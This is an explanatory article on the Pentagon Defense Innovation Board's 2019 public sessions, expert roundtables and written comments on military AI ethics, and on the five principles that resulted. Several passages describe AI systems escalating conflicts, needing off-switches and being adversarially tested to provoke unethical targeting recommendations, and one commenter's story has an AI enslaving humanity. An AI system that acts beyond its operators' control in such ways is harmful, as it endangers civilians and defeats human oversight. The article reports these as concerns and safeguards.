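# The Defense Innovation Board's 2018–2019 public listening sessions on military AI ethics

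## Why did the Pentagon consult the public on AI ethics, and which meetings took place?

The Defense Innovation Board's public listening sessions on military AI ethics were two open meetings in the spring of 2019. Anyone who signed up could tell the board, which advises the Pentagon, how the US military should or should not use artificial intelligence. The first session was at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh on 14 March, and the second was at Stanford University in California on 25 April. They were the open part of a longer study that also drew on closed discussions with specialists, interviews and written comments. The study ended on 31 October 2019, when the board recommended five principles to the Department of Defense: military AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable.

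The department had asked for the study in July 2018, weeks after Google, under pressure from its staff, decided to give up a Pentagon AI contract. Given that timing, the study may have been an open consultation on a hard question or an effort to regain the trust of engineers the military needed.

### The board and its chairman

The Defense Innovation Board was a committee of outside technologists, executives and academics that advised the US Secretary of Defense. It started work in April 2016 with a two-year, renewable mandate, according to *'Exciting, Crucial' Time in Artificial intelligence Development, Official Tells Innovation Board* (Ferdinando, 2018), a report from the Defense Department's news service. The board's *Open Meeting Minutes* (2019) for July 2019 list ten voting members, including the astrophysicist Neil deGrasse Tyson, the Google vice-president Milo Medin, the California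 Institute of Technology professor Richard Murray and Michael McQuade, a former executive of the aerospace company United Technologies.

Eric Schmidt, who chaired the Defense Innovation Board, had close ties to Google, whose withdrawal had helped bring about the ethics study. He had been executive chairman of Alphabet, Google's parent company, and in July 2018 was still a technical adviser to Alphabet's board.

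The board could only advise the department. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the report that closed the study, states that the board "does not speak for DoD" and that the department alone would decide what to do with the recommendations. The department had followed the board's advice before. The board's first recommendations, in October 2016, included a central organisation for applied AI research, and the department founded one, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, in June 2018, according to GovAI's *JAIC*.

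The board's legal form explains why one of the planned sessions never happened. The board was a federal advisory committee, an outside body under a 1972 law on open government, so it had to announce its public meetings in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The rules call for fifteen calendar days' notice, but the department can waive the waiting period. It did so for the board's autumn 2018 meeting, and *Defense Innovation Board; Notice of Federal Advisory Committee Meeting* (2018) appeared in the Federal Register on 10 October, the day of the meeting.

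### Project Maven and the request of July 2018

Project Maven was a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone video. Google joined it under an 18-month contract signed in September 2017. Defence officials insisted that the software would only reduce the workload of human analysts. But according to Defense One's *Pentagon Seeks a List of Ethical Principles for Using AI in War* (2019), they also acknowledged that the larger aim was to help the military do its work better, and that this work sometimes includes killing people.

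Many Google employees objected to that. In April 2018 staff wrote a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, arguing that Google "should not be in the business of war", as Castelino (2018) reported in *Google Renounces AI Work on Weapons*. More than 4,000 people signed it, and at least a dozen employees resigned. On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran the company's cloud business, told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 and would not follow it with another, according to Fortune's *Google Won’t Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests* (2018). Google then published AI principles that included a promise not to develop AI for weapons. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports that the company dropped this promise in February 2025 and later agreed to let the military use its Gemini models on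 classified networks, although hundreds of staff objected.

On 11 July 2018, about six weeks after Greene's announcement, Pentagon official Brendan McCord told the board that the department wanted its help in developing "AI principles for defense". He was speaking at the board's quarterly public meeting in Mountain View, California. McCord, head of machine learning at the Defense Innovation Unit Experimental (DIUx), the department's Silicon Valley outpost, expected the principles before the end of the year. C4ISRNET's *For DIUx, the future of AI is more than JAIC* (2018) linked McCord's request directly to the Google protest and noted that Google and IBM had already issued their own principles to calm employees and the public.

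Accounts differ on who in the department wanted the study. Nextgov's *Defense Innovation Board to Explore the Ethics of AI in War* (2018) credits the Secretary of Defense, James Mattis, while Inside Defense names Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer. Both may be right, since Joshua Marcuse, the board's executive director, told Defense One that the demand came from within the department, particularly from Deasy, and that Mattis fully backed it.

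Both officials and critics have described the department's wish to reassure the technology industry. Marcuse said that showing caution and rigour would answer many of the concerns of "partners and potential partners". According to Defense One, officials also hoped that published principles would spare companies from telling the public and their employees different things about military work. Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association, who took part in one of the board's closed discussions, said the department's leaders knew that they depended on Silicon Valley for talent and feared more resistance of the kind they had met at Google. In *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, Klare (2019) also described the study as a response "of sorts" to the growing campaign for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons.

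The department also had a practical reason to consult the public. It had a policy on autonomy in weapons but none on its wider use of AI, as Paul Scharre, a defence analyst and the author of a book on autonomous weapons, pointed out to Defense One. Congress had noticed the gap too. The 2019 defence authorisation act required a senior official to develop ethical and legal policies for military AI, and the board presented its study as support for that work. The department could have wanted both better rules and better relations with engineers, and Marcuse argued for both.

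### The rules already in force

Two bodies of rules already governed much of what worried the critics, and the board built on both.

Directive 3000.09, the department's 2012 policy on autonomy in weapons, defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by a human operator. It does not ban such weapons, but it requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. Defense One overstated the directive when it described it as giving a human a veto over any action by an autonomous system in combat, since the definition covers weapons that engage targets with no further human input. The directive also does not cover AI as such, or AI outside weapon systems, such as Maven's software for sorting drone video.

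The other was the law of war, also known as international humanitarian law, which governs armed conflict through treaties, such as the 1949 Geneva Conventions, and settled state practice. Two of its requirements recur in arguments about AI. Attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, and they must not launch an attack if they expect the harm to civilians to be excessive in relation to the military advantage. These duties fall on people, not machines. A commander who uses a weapon that picks its own targets must still judge whether the harm would be excessive, and hold back if so. The longer supporting document to the Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* explains that the same rules apply whether or not a weapon contains AI.

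VentureBeat's *The U.S. military wants your opinion on AI ethics* reports that Charles Allen, a lawyer for the department, opened the Stanford session by citing humanitarian law, the 2012 directive and the department's own 1,200-page manual on the law of war. In the department's view, the public was therefore commenting on what to add to existing rules, but some speakers wanted the rules themselves to change.

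### The plan: a closed and an open meeting on each campus

On the morning of 10 October 2018, the board met in private at the Pentagon, with talks on AI scheduled with the Secretary of Defense and the chief information officer. That afternoon, at a public meeting in Washington, it approved a plan to collect views for nine months. Marcuse promised to include "AI skeptics, department critics and leading AI engineers" who had never worked with the department. McQuade told the meeting that the board's whole purpose in the exercise was "to gather voices".

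Schmidt gave the work to the board's Science and Technology Subcommittee, which planned visits to Harvard, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford. Each visit was to include an invitation-only roundtable for experts and a public listening session where anyone could address the board members present. People who could not travel could comment through the board's website.

### What happened at each university

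| University | Expert roundtable (closed) | Public listening session |
|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 22 January 2019 | Announced for 23 January; cancelled |
| Carnegie Mellon | 13 March 2019 | 14 March 2019 |
| Stanford | 26 April 2019, in two groups | 25 April 2019 |

The Harvard session was to open the series at the university's Belfer Center, a research centre on international affairs, before the kind of academics and ethicists who had been most doubtful about military AI. A federal government shutdown prevented it by closing the office that produces the Federal Register, where the board had to publish notice of a public meeting under a law meant to keep advisory committees open. The department had waived the fifteen-day notice period in October, but a waiver would not have helped this time because no notice could appear at all. Only the closed roundtable went ahead, since it was not a public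 meeting.

Harvard did not host a public session, although several press reports state or imply that it did. VentureBeat, for instance, called the Stanford meeting the third and last in a public series that had begun at Harvard. But Inside Defense's *DIB kicks off public debate over AI principles for the U.S. military* (2019), dated 14 March, describes the Carnegie Mellon meeting as the board's first public one on the principles, and the board's final report counts two public sessions in all. The mistake is understandable because the board had announced three sessions, and Carnegie Mellon University's *News Briefs* still listed three when they invited the campus to the March meeting. In July, the board's minutes referred to "data gathering sessions" at all three universities, which is accurate only if one counts the closed discussions.

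More experts wanted to attend the Stanford roundtable than one conversation could usefully hold, so the board split it into two on 26 April. The board's report lists three closed roundtables, one for each university, but because of the split, the experts met in four groups.

The timetable slipped. McCord had spoken of having principles ready in 2018, and by January 2019 the board was aiming for its June meeting. It voted on them on 31 October 2019, fifteen months after the request.

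### How a member of the public could take part

The board announced both remaining sessions in the Federal Register (2019) on 15 February, four weeks before the first. Both took place on Thursday afternoons, with two and a half hours scheduled at Carnegie Mellon and three at Stanford. People had to register on the board's website about two days ahead to attend in person or receive a link to the live webcast. Seating was first come, first served.

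Anyone who wished to speak had to email a request by the same deadline, with a copy or summary of their remarks for the archive. Each speaker had up to five minutes, compared with two at the board's ordinary quarterly meetings. People could also ask to speak on the day if time remained, and online viewers received instructions for sending comments during the session.

The Stanford session does not seem to have run short of time. About two dozen people spoke, and the official recording, DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board public listening session on AI ethics, Stanford, CA* (2019), lasts an hour and 37 minutes, little more than half the announced time.

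The board published transcripts of both sessions and also took written comments, which were more practical for people who could not attend on a weekday afternoon in Pittsburgh or Stanford. Comments on a particular session were due two days before it, but the board accepted general comments through its website until 30 September 2019, a month before the final vote. It received almost 200 pages of written comments in total.

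### Who sat at the closed roundtables

The Defense Innovation Board's staff chose whom to invite to the roundtables, looking for people from different disciplines and with different "levels of support (or lack thereof)" for the Department of Defense. Each invited expert could pick one of the three universities. The board's supporting document lists 38 participants.

Several participants were prominent in AI research or worked for technology companies. Yann LeCun was chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Fei-Fei Li was a professor of computer science at Stanford. Dario Amodei was research director at OpenAI and Jack Clark was its policy director; both later helped found Anthropic. Staff from Microsoft, Intel and Bosch also took part. Although Google had left Maven, one of its product managers, Frank Long, participated too, and two more Google employees, who worked on policy and government affairs,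 are on a separate list of people the board interviewed.

The board also kept Marcuse's promise to bring in critics. Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University in Britain, had long questioned the military use of AI. Marta Kosmyna was the Silicon Valley representative of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that seeks a ban on fully autonomous weapons. Klare came from the Arms Control Association. Neil Davison was a policy adviser in the arms unit of the International Committee of the Red Cross, which works to uphold the law of war.

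The list also included many scholars, among them the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain, the Princeton computer scientist Ed Felten and the philosopher Seth Lazar of the Australian National University. Another name on it was John Allen, a retired general who was president of the Brookings Institution, a Washington research institute. About a third of those listed held posts at one of the three host universities, so the choice of campuses also influenced which experts were included.

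The list does not link participants to campuses, so readers cannot tell from it who met whom, or whether the critics were in the same room as the engineers. It also leaves out several participants who asked the board not to name them. The board added that the participants and their organisations did not necessarily endorse the principles or anything else that came of the consultations. Transcripts record what people said at the two public sessions. For the roundtables, the supporting document lists names and job titles but does not record who argued for what.

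## Who spoke in public, and what did they ask for?

The press quoted ten of the roughly two dozen people who spoke at Stanford. Some wanted limits on autonomous weapons, if possible in a treaty. Others assumed the military would use AI and asked for safeguards, while the veterans mostly wanted AI used more widely. The written comments were similarly divided. The press reported much less about the earlier session at Carnegie Mellon.

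### Carnegie Mellon, 14 March 2019

The first public session, at Carnegie Mellon University, fell on the last day of spring break, so many students were probably away. The university had invited its staff and students to a campus theatre from 1:30 to 4 p.m., and registration closed on 8 March, the day the break began. The official video, DVIDS's *Defense Innovation Board Public Listening Session on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (2019), lasts an hour and 14 minutes, about half the scheduled time.

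Local coverage was limited. The Pittsburgh Business Times (2019) described the session as the board's attempt to learn what the public thought. Only the official transcript and the video record who spoke and what they asked for.

Inside Defense noted that Carnegie Mellon already had a range of contracts with the Defense Department, including one to run the Software Engineering Institute. The US Army had also launched an AI task force on the campus six weeks earlier.

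David Danks, a philosopher at the university and co-host of the board's visit, said in an interview published on the day of the session that he worried less about robot soldiers than about software that sorts intelligence (Maderer, 2019, *The Balance of AI, Ethics and the Military*). He said that military staff in practice no longer look at raw data, but at data that machine-learning models have already shaped. An officer might therefore choose to bomb a building that is actually a hospital, because an algorithm mislabelled it. Danks said he would be shocked if a misclassification had not already led to a bombing, but he cited no case. Directive 3000.09 would not cover the hospital example, because a person chooses the target and the AI is outside the weapon.

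Danks nevertheless favoured working with the military because he thought the university could not otherwise influence how the military used AI. He accepted that the university risked complicity in abuses, and wanted oversight for that reason.

### The department's case at Stanford

Charles Allen, the department's deputy general counsel for international affairs, spoke before the public did. He set out three ways the law of war could guide military AI, according to C4ISRNET (2019). If AI supports an activity the law already regulates, such as an attack, the rules for that activity still apply. The law's general principles also apply, including distinction, proportionality and military necessity, which permits only measures needed to defeat the enemy that the law does not otherwise forbid. Finally, the department could use AI to protect civilians better than it does now.

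Allen focused mostly on protecting civilians. He compared the lives AI might save in war with those it might save in self-driving cars, and said that weapons that recognise targets automatically could strike more accurately and harm fewer civilians. His main example was Project Maven. He argued that the software would let analysts search more footage, and VentureBeat quotes him as saying it could mean "better identification of civilians". The Joint Artificial Intelligence Center had also adapted Maven to help emergency crews identify objects in wildfires and hurricanes.

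Allen drew on an argument that the United States had made in Geneva, where governments were discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms. In an August 2018 paper that the Defense Innovation Board quotes in its supporting document, the United States argued that if a new technology advances the values behind the law of war, such as the protection of civilians, using it is likely to be more ethical than refraining. Several speakers at Stanford doubted that this condition would be met.

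Lucy Suchman, a sociologist at Lancaster University, questioned the claim about accuracy. She asked the board to distinguish between hitting the person a weapon is aimed at and correctly identifying that person as a lawful target. A more precise weapon helps only with the first. She said identification had become harder even for people, because in irregular warfare it is often unclear who counts as a combatant or an imminent threat.

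Maven is not a full answer to this point, although it is meant for identification rather than aiming. Software may correctly identify a man and a truck in a video, but whether the man is a lawful target depends on what he is doing and for whom. If trained analysts disagree about that, the software has no reliable answers to learn from. Allen's argument is stronger for distinctive-looking objects, such as an ambulance or a tank, than for people without uniforms.

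### Limits on autonomous weapons

Marta Kosmyna spoke for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which wanted governments to ban fully autonomous weapons before any army fielded them. In a statement she delivered at the United Nations in October 2019, the campaign said it had more than 130 member organisations in 60 countries (Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, 2019).

Kosmyna told the board that autonomous weapons create an accountability gap. International law requires an individual human to be responsible, but after an unlawful attack it might be unclear whether to blame the programmer, the commander or the machine. The department could reply that the law already places the duties on the commander who uses the weapon. Kosmyna also raised a harder question, whether commanders would be able and willing to understand how an algorithm reaches its conclusions. A commander who cannot predict what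 a weapon will attack cannot estimate the harm it will do or judge whether that harm would be excessive.

She also disputed the humanitarian case for full autonomy. She said semi-autonomous systems, which engage only targets a human has selected, could achieve greater accuracy, fewer shots and fewer deaths. Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales in Australia, made the same argument in one of the 17 written submissions in the Defense Innovation Board's *Public Comments* (2019). He suggested weapons in which people choose the targets and AI decides when to prevent an attack. He called current AI "very brittle" and predicted that giving it full control would lead to war crimes.

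This is a good reply to Allen, whose case rested on accuracy, but it is weaker against two other military reasons for autonomy. A human may be too slow to approve each shot, for instance against many incoming missiles, and an enemy may jam the radio link between the weapon and its operator.

In its submission of 9 August 2019, the Arms Control Association asked the department to require, without exception, that human operators exercise practical control over any AI-equipped weapon. It also wanted any such weapon to disarm automatically or return to base if it lost contact with its operators. This would prevent the weapon from continuing to attack after circumstances had changed, but it would also let an enemy stop the attack by jamming communications. The military was already working on the opposite approach. Lydia Kostopoulos, a technology specialist who had worked at the National Defense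 University, mentioned in her comment a programme for drones that work together where an enemy contests their operations, and she expected it to give the United States an advantage.

The association separately asked the department to keep humans fully in control of all nuclear command and launch systems, and to rule out ever leaving the decision to start a nuclear attack to AI or to lower-level officers. It feared that AI systems could provoke an accidental nuclear war by hunting for an adversary's nuclear forces, or start one by misreading signs of an attack and choosing the response themselves, possibly after being hacked. Because other countries were developing the same technology, the association wanted the United States to propose immediate negotiations on a binding agreement to keep AI-equipped weapons and nuclear launch systems under human control.

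The International Committee of the Red Cross sent a longer paper, dated 6 June 2019. It did not oppose new military technology as such, and accepted that AI might help soldiers to spare civilians by giving them more information sooner. For autonomous weapons, it wanted governments to agree on limits covering:

- how closely people must supervise a weapon and whether they can switch it off;
- how predictable and reliable it must be;
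- what it may attack, where, and for how long.

The Red Cross was concerned about AI that advises people as well as AI in weapons. Such advice can influence whom an army attacks or detains, and bad advice can lead to violations of the law even when a human makes the final decision. The Red Cross therefore asked for human control and judgement in any decision with serious consequences for people's lives. This might mean designing a system to work at "human speed", so that its users have time to think.

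The Red Cross and the department agree that the law of war binds people, not machines, but they differ on how much a person must decide. The department reads the law as allowing a commander to let a weapon select its own targets after judging its likely effects and taking feasible precautions. The Red Cross argued that the law requires judgements specific to each context, and that weapons must be designed so that combatants can make them. On that view, a general assessment before launch may not be enough if the weapon then operates for hours among civilians.

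### Safeguards for the systems the military uses

Other contributors focused on how AI fails. Herb Lin, a Stanford professor, told the board that people tend to trust computers too much. He wanted military AI to report how confident it was in its conclusions, and sometimes to report that it had no idea what it was doing. Kostopoulos similarly proposed in writing that intelligence produced by AI carry an "algorithm confidence" rating. Such a rating would help only if it were accurate, because a system that reports high confidence when it is wrong could worsen the excessive trust Lin described.

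Kostopoulos also suggested that the department keep logs of all machine activity, audit algorithms against its legal and ethical rules, and include the uncertainty of AI in its estimates of damage from attacks. She thought the department's existing hotline for reporting fraud and waste could also take ethical concerns about military technology from staff afraid to raise them with colleagues. She wanted officers to practise making quick ethical decisions in table-top exercises, because AI would leave them less time to decide in combat.

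Amanda Askell, a research scientist at OpenAI, described how an AI failure could start a conflict that nobody wanted. A system steering military vehicles might meet conditions unlike any it had processed before and send the vehicles into foreign territory. The other country could not easily tell the error from an attack. A complete ban on autonomous weapons would not remove this danger, because no one would have fired a weapon.

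Askell thought that policymakers should work closely with the people who build the systems rather than rely on imperfect checks, because only those people may be able to foresee some failures. Experts from industry and universities might even need to work full time on preventing accidents and misuse. But she saw a "fairly large intellectual divide" between AI researchers and defence experts. In her view, many researchers did not understand the department's concerns and were uncomfortable with their work doing harm, and defence experts possibly understood the researchers no better.

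Mira Lane, who led work on ethics and society at Microsoft, also doubted that programmers could foresee everything their code would do. New technology always brings "new domains of ignorance", she said, and the needs of war might change a weapon's design in ways its makers had not intended. She proposed building in quick cycles of feedback and correction so that developers find flaws early. She also reminded the board that police forces might later adopt what the military developed.

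The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on risks from advanced technology, wanted testers to look for ethical failures before a system went into use. Anthony Aguirre, one of its founders, said at Stanford that they should try to manipulate a system into making unethical decisions. They could do this with adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make an AI system go wrong. His example was fighters who launch rockets from a school to shield themselves from attack. A test could check whether a targeting system in that situation would recommend a strike that kills the children inside. An ordinary accuracy test might miss this fault, since the system could identify the rocket launcher perfectly and still recommend an unlawful attack.

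The Future of Life Institute had written to the board on 4 March, before either session. Its letter, *FLI Comments to DIB on AI Principles for Defense* (2019), called the board's work on principles "a critical next step" towards the responsible use of AI. The institute's 11 recommendations included always preserving human judgement and control, and creating a central inventory of the military's autonomous systems, which the department's inspector general and committees of Congress would oversee. The inventory would have let elected politicians find out which autonomous systems the department was using, whereas most of the other safeguards that people proposed would have left the department to check itself.

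### Faster adoption and foreign rivals

The veterans quoted from the Stanford session were more worried about what would happen without AI. Peter Dixon, a former marine who had served in Iraq and Afghanistan, thought that AI that identifies people in drone video could already save lives. He asked whether having information or lacking it would cause more civilian casualties. That is a fair question for critics of Maven, but it assumes that the information is right, and Danks's hospital example shows what can happen when it is wrong. Dixon ran Second Front Systems, a company that received department money to recruit technical talent. Bow Rodgers, a Vietnam veteran who headed the business accelerator Vet-Tech, spoke about soldiers killed by their own side and the difficulty of telling targets apart in combat. He wanted the military to apply AI to hard problems like these.

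Glenn Kesselman, a retired army colonel, was concerned about China. He told the board that fragmented American policy on AI put the military in particular at a strategic disadvantage. He wanted senior leaders to match the Chinese government's effort so that the United States could keep its lead in both ethics and the ability to produce AI systems.

Two written comments went further. Brian Michelson, who gave his affiliation only as "Private Sector", wrote in a two-sentence comment that the greatest risk was that an overly cautious approach to research and testing would stifle American creativity while rivals pressed ahead. Amir Husain of the AI company SparkCognition wanted machines to take over dangerous logistics and maintenance work first. He wrote that more accurate AI munitions could later carry smaller explosive charges and so kill fewer bystanders. He also asked whether only humans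 should make decisions to kill even if data showed that AI systems caused less unintended harm.

Husain also responded to the complaint that nobody can check how a neural network reaches its decisions. He suggested that a simpler, fully transparent program could block any action outside fixed limits, and that people's explanations of their own decisions are often after-the-fact rationalisations. Such a program would be useful where engineers can define the limit precisely, such as a boundary on a map, but a rule against excessive harm to civilians is much harder to express in code.

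Fear of rivals extended beyond the people who wanted faster adoption. Lane said that "the threat gets a vote", meaning that if adversaries built autonomous weapons while Americans debated the ethics, the United States would have to respond with suitable technology. She asked what the department could do worldwide to encourage responsible development.

Walsh disagreed with Kesselman and Lane about what competition required. He told the Stanford session that the United States would not keep a technical lead because AI, unlike nuclear weapons, is easy to copy and needs no rare materials. He said Americans should therefore expect to face AI weapons themselves. In his written comment, he added that a country need not copy every weapon its enemies use. He suggested that nets might be the best defence against a swarm of drones, and said that the United States does not answer chemical weapons with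 chemical weapons. He urged the department and American diplomats to support similar limits on fully autonomous weapons.

Autonomous weapons are easy to copy, which makes a lead short-lived but would also make a ban hard to enforce. Walsh replied that chemical weapons are simple too, and that treaties and sanctions had stopped their spread. He overstated this success, since he acknowledged in the same comment that some countries still use them. Autonomous weapons would probably be harder to police, because a permitted semi-autonomous weapon may differ from a banned autonomous one only in its software.

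### How public were the public comments?

Most of the ten Stanford speakers quoted in the press already had a professional interest in the subject. Seven were researchers, campaigners or people who worked on ethics at technology companies, and the other three were the veterans. Three of the ten, Kosmyna, Suchman and Lane, are also on the board's list of roundtable participants, so the board could hear from them in private and in public. They may have come to Stanford for the roundtable the next day. Reporters tend to quote well-known people, and the speakers they left out may have included more ordinary citizens. But VentureBeat describes the speakers as a whole similarly, as representatives of organisations, professors, military contractors and veterans.

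Eight of the 17 written comments in the Defense Innovation Board's compilation also came from people or organisations that the board heard at Stanford, at a roundtable or in an interview. Lin and Walsh had both spoken at Stanford. The philosopher Seth Lazar, who sent his own comment, had taken part in a roundtable, as had Michael Klare of the Arms Control Association and Neil Davison of the Red Cross. The board interviewed Kostopoulos.

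Some contributors came from outside these circles. Jonathan Rodriguez, a research manager at the company behind Snapchat, warned that using AI to improve military decisions was "extremely likely to backfire". Most of his comment is a short story set in 2042, in which a sabotaged robot shoots the president and an AI released to find the culprits enslaves humanity. Others promoted a technology. Brian Sager, of the data company Omnity, cautioned that computers are poor at making judgements and that the military should obtain its data ethically, then offered the board a demonstration of his firm's product. Anne Lee of the arms manufacturer Raytheon suggested using deep learning to speed up command decisions and did not discuss ethics.

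Monique Kuykendoll Quarterman, who worked with technology start-ups, objected to the board's make-up. Quarterman welcomed the number of women on it but thought it had too few members of Hispanic or African descent, groups that made up about a third of the American population. Quarterman also wanted the board to include younger people and people on low or middle incomes. Facial recognition had already failed on the faces of minorities, and Quarterman feared that a board without enough members from those groups would overlook whom such mistakes were most likely to harm. Quarterman offered to help the board find candidates.

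## What did the final principles take from the comments?

The October 2019 principles included much of what people had asked for on testing, bias and shutting systems down, usually in weaker form. They did not include a ban on autonomous weapons, a rule on AI in nuclear command or a list of military AI systems that Congress could inspect.

### How the board wrote the principles

The Defense Innovation Board's supporting document names its writers as Heather Roff, an outside expert attached to the board for the project, and the members of the Science and Technology Subcommittee. They began drafting after the roundtables and public sessions, drawing on those discussions and the written comments. Roff, board members and staff also surveyed other organisations' published AI principles and asked outside specialists to review the draft. Roff's earlier work included two 2016 briefing papers on human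 control of autonomous weapons for delegates to the Geneva talks.

The department had its own input into the drafting. In August 2018 it formed an informal working group of about 25 defence organisations, including all the armed services, their lawyers and the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center. Officials from partner countries took part too. The group met 13 times, roughly once a month, and helped the board gather information.

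More than 20 generals, admirals and senior civilian officials later cross-examined the draft and pointed out problems it might cause in military operations. The board says their comments helped it refine the recommendations "without compromising mission effectiveness". Unlike the people who spoke at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, who had no draft to respond to, the officials could object to particular words. The board also tested the draft against realistic policy problems and current intelligence about how AI might be used in war. It did this through a classified "red team" session, in which participants look for weaknesses, and a tabletop exercise, in which they talk through invented scenarios.

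The board reduced its initial 25 draft principles to five, according to Federal News Network's *Defense Innovation Board seeks ‘off switch’ to keep rogue AI in check*.

### The five principles and twelve recommendations

The Defense Innovation Board's final report asks the department to make it a goal that its use of AI, in combat and elsewhere, is:

- **Responsible.** People should exercise "appropriate levels of judgment" and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI systems, and for the outcomes.
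- **Equitable.** The department should take deliberate steps to avoid unintended bias that would inadvertently harm people.
- **Traceable.** The department's AI engineering should be advanced enough for technical experts to have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how developers built it and how it operates. Methods, data sources, design procedures and documentation should be transparent and open to audit.
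- **Reliable.** Each system should have an explicit, well-defined domain of use. The department should test and assure its safety, security and robustness within that domain throughout its life.
- **Governable.** Systems should do what their designers intended, and be able to detect and avoid unintended harm or disruption. They should also allow "human or automated disengagement or deactivation" if, once deployed, they show unintended behaviour, such as escalating a conflict.

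The supporting document adds that some principles may override others, depending on the context.

The board made twelve recommendations for putting the principles into practice. It wanted the department to adopt the principles formally, set up a senior steering committee under the deputy secretary, and have the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center check that projects followed them. It called for AI training at every rank, a stronger discipline of AI engineering, better testing, benchmarks for reliability and a method for ranking uses of AI by risk. It also proposed an annual conference and research on escalation and deterrence, AI safety and how to make AI results reproducible. GovCIO Media's *Defense Innovation Board Proposes Key AI Ethics Principles* reports that Michael McQuade, who presented the report, picked out four recommendations as the most important: a formal response from the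 department, AI engineering, the risk method and the conference.

### Requests and results

| Request | Result | Closest text |
|---|---|---|
| Ban or treaty on fully autonomous weapons | Left out | A footnote mentions calls for a ban; recommendation 5 suggests research on commitments between nations |
| Firm human control of weapons | Weakened | "Responsible" |
| A means of switching systems off | Partly adopted | "Governable" |
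| Tests that try to provoke unethical decisions | Weakened | "Reliable"; recommendation 8 on testing |
| Central inventory open to outside oversight | Left out | Recommendation 9 on ranking uses by risk |
| No AI control of nuclear launch | Left out | A footnote reports two people's personal opposition |
| Action on bias | Adopted, with more emphasis on non-combat uses | "Equitable" |

The board said in a footnote to the supporting document that it had received comments in favour of a ban, and it referred readers to an appendix on the law of war. The appendix repeats the department's position on existing law and does not discuss the arguments for a ban.

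On human control, the board borrowed the word "appropriate" from Directive 3000.09. To justify the word, the supporting document cites a 2016 American statement in Geneva that no single standard could suit every weapon, because the right level of human judgment depends on factors such as what the weapon does, how close civilians are and how its operator can control it. This is a fair argument for flexibility, since a ship's defence against missiles and a drone over a city need different supervision. But it does not set the minimum that the Arms Control Association and the Red Cross had wanted.

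Eric Schmidt, the board's chairman, sounded stricter than the text. Federal News Network quotes him as saying there was a line that should not be crossed, because doing so would violate the notion of "a human in the loop". The supporting document says humans cannot be in the loop all the time, because of the number of interactions, the time and the cost, but that people remain responsible for what the systems do.

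In its letter, the Future of Life Institute had asked the department to keep the directive's wording on appropriate human judgment, and the board kept it. The institute had also wanted the United States to persuade allies and rivals to adopt the same standard, but none of the twelve recommendations proposes this.

The institute had less success with its proposal for an inventory of AI systems. It worried that front-line units would use AI for unintended tasks, or that two systems would interact in unforeseen ways. It therefore wanted the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center to record each system's purpose, its acceptable uses and any exemptions from the department's rules. The board recommended that the center classify uses of AI by their ethical, legal and safety risks. This could help officials decide how closely to examine a targeting system or a payroll program, but Congress could not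 use it to find out which systems the department had.

The board did ask for more testing, and the supporting document recommends "adaptive red teaming". Neither the principle nor the recommendation on testing mentions the institute's idea of provoking unethical decisions. The board also asked the department to assure the reliability of its systems, though the document says that testing several AI systems together adequately "may in fact be impossible" because nobody can simulate every situation they might face.

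The Arms Control Association's request on nuclear weapons led only to a footnote. Two scholars associated with the US Air Force had recently proposed an AI-based nuclear command system similar to Russia's "dead hand", which is meant to allow retaliation even if an attack has killed the country's leaders. According to the footnote, the proposal had met serious scepticism, and the former deputy defence secretary Robert Work and Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, the head of the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, had said they personally felt no one should deploy such systems. Their opinions did not bind the department.

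Bias is the clearest match between the comments and the final principles, but the board's explanation is narrower than the principle. Klare linked "equitable" to worries, raised by Google's protesting staff, about bias in software that identifies targets. The supporting document says the principle might apply more to non-combat systems, because in combat the department already intends to harm its enemies. One of its examples is software that learns from biased personnel records and recommends people for promotion. The board avoided the more usual word "fair" because of a military saying that fights should not be fair. It wanted some bias in targeting systems so that they would find enemy fighters more successfully and harm civilians less.

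Some of the smaller proposals also have counterparts in the supporting document. Herb Lin had wanted AI to indicate when it was unsure, and the document says that high-risk systems "need to know when they do not know something" and should then, depending on the case, ask a human operator for guidance or stop. Lydia Kostopoulos had asked for logs of machine activity, and the document suggests recording who uses a system and for what purpose. The recommendations do not include her idea of using the department's hotline for ethical concerns. The Future of Life Institute had asked for regular training in machine ethics and AI safety for operators of important systems. The board's recommendation on training covers AI skills and knowledge but does not mention ethics.

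### Did the comments cause the wording?

Even where the final text matches a commenter's request, that does not show that the comment caused the wording. The phrase about appropriate judgment dates from 2012. The board chose the word "traceable" to align with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development's AI principles, which the United States had approved in May 2019. Fairness was already a common theme in AI ethics, according to the supporting document.

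Klare, who had attended a roundtable, wrote that each of the five principles was meant to address concerns that participants had raised. This is plausible, but the same concerns also reached the board through its interviews, its reading and the department's working group. The document states that the senior officials' objections helped to refine the recommendations, which is clearer evidence of influence than it gives for any member of the public.

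The Defense Innovation Board does not seem to have answered comments individually. The contents page of its compilation lists the submissions but no replies. The footnote on a ban comes closest to a response, but it does not name anyone.

People also could not get an answer at the Defense Innovation Board's meeting at Georgetown University in Washington on 31 October 2019, where the board approved the principles. The agenda put public comments after the vote, and the minutes record that members were not permitted to respond to them. One person asked how to avoid racial bias in facial recognition. Another asked, "What makes AI different?", a question the supporting document discusses for several pages.

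### The off-switch

The request for an off-switch is the easiest to trace through to the final text, because the board debated it in public and changed the wording.

Under the Arms Control Association's rule, a weapon should disarm or return to base if it loses contact with its operators. The rule is precise enough that engineers can test it by cutting the link and checking whether the weapon does so.

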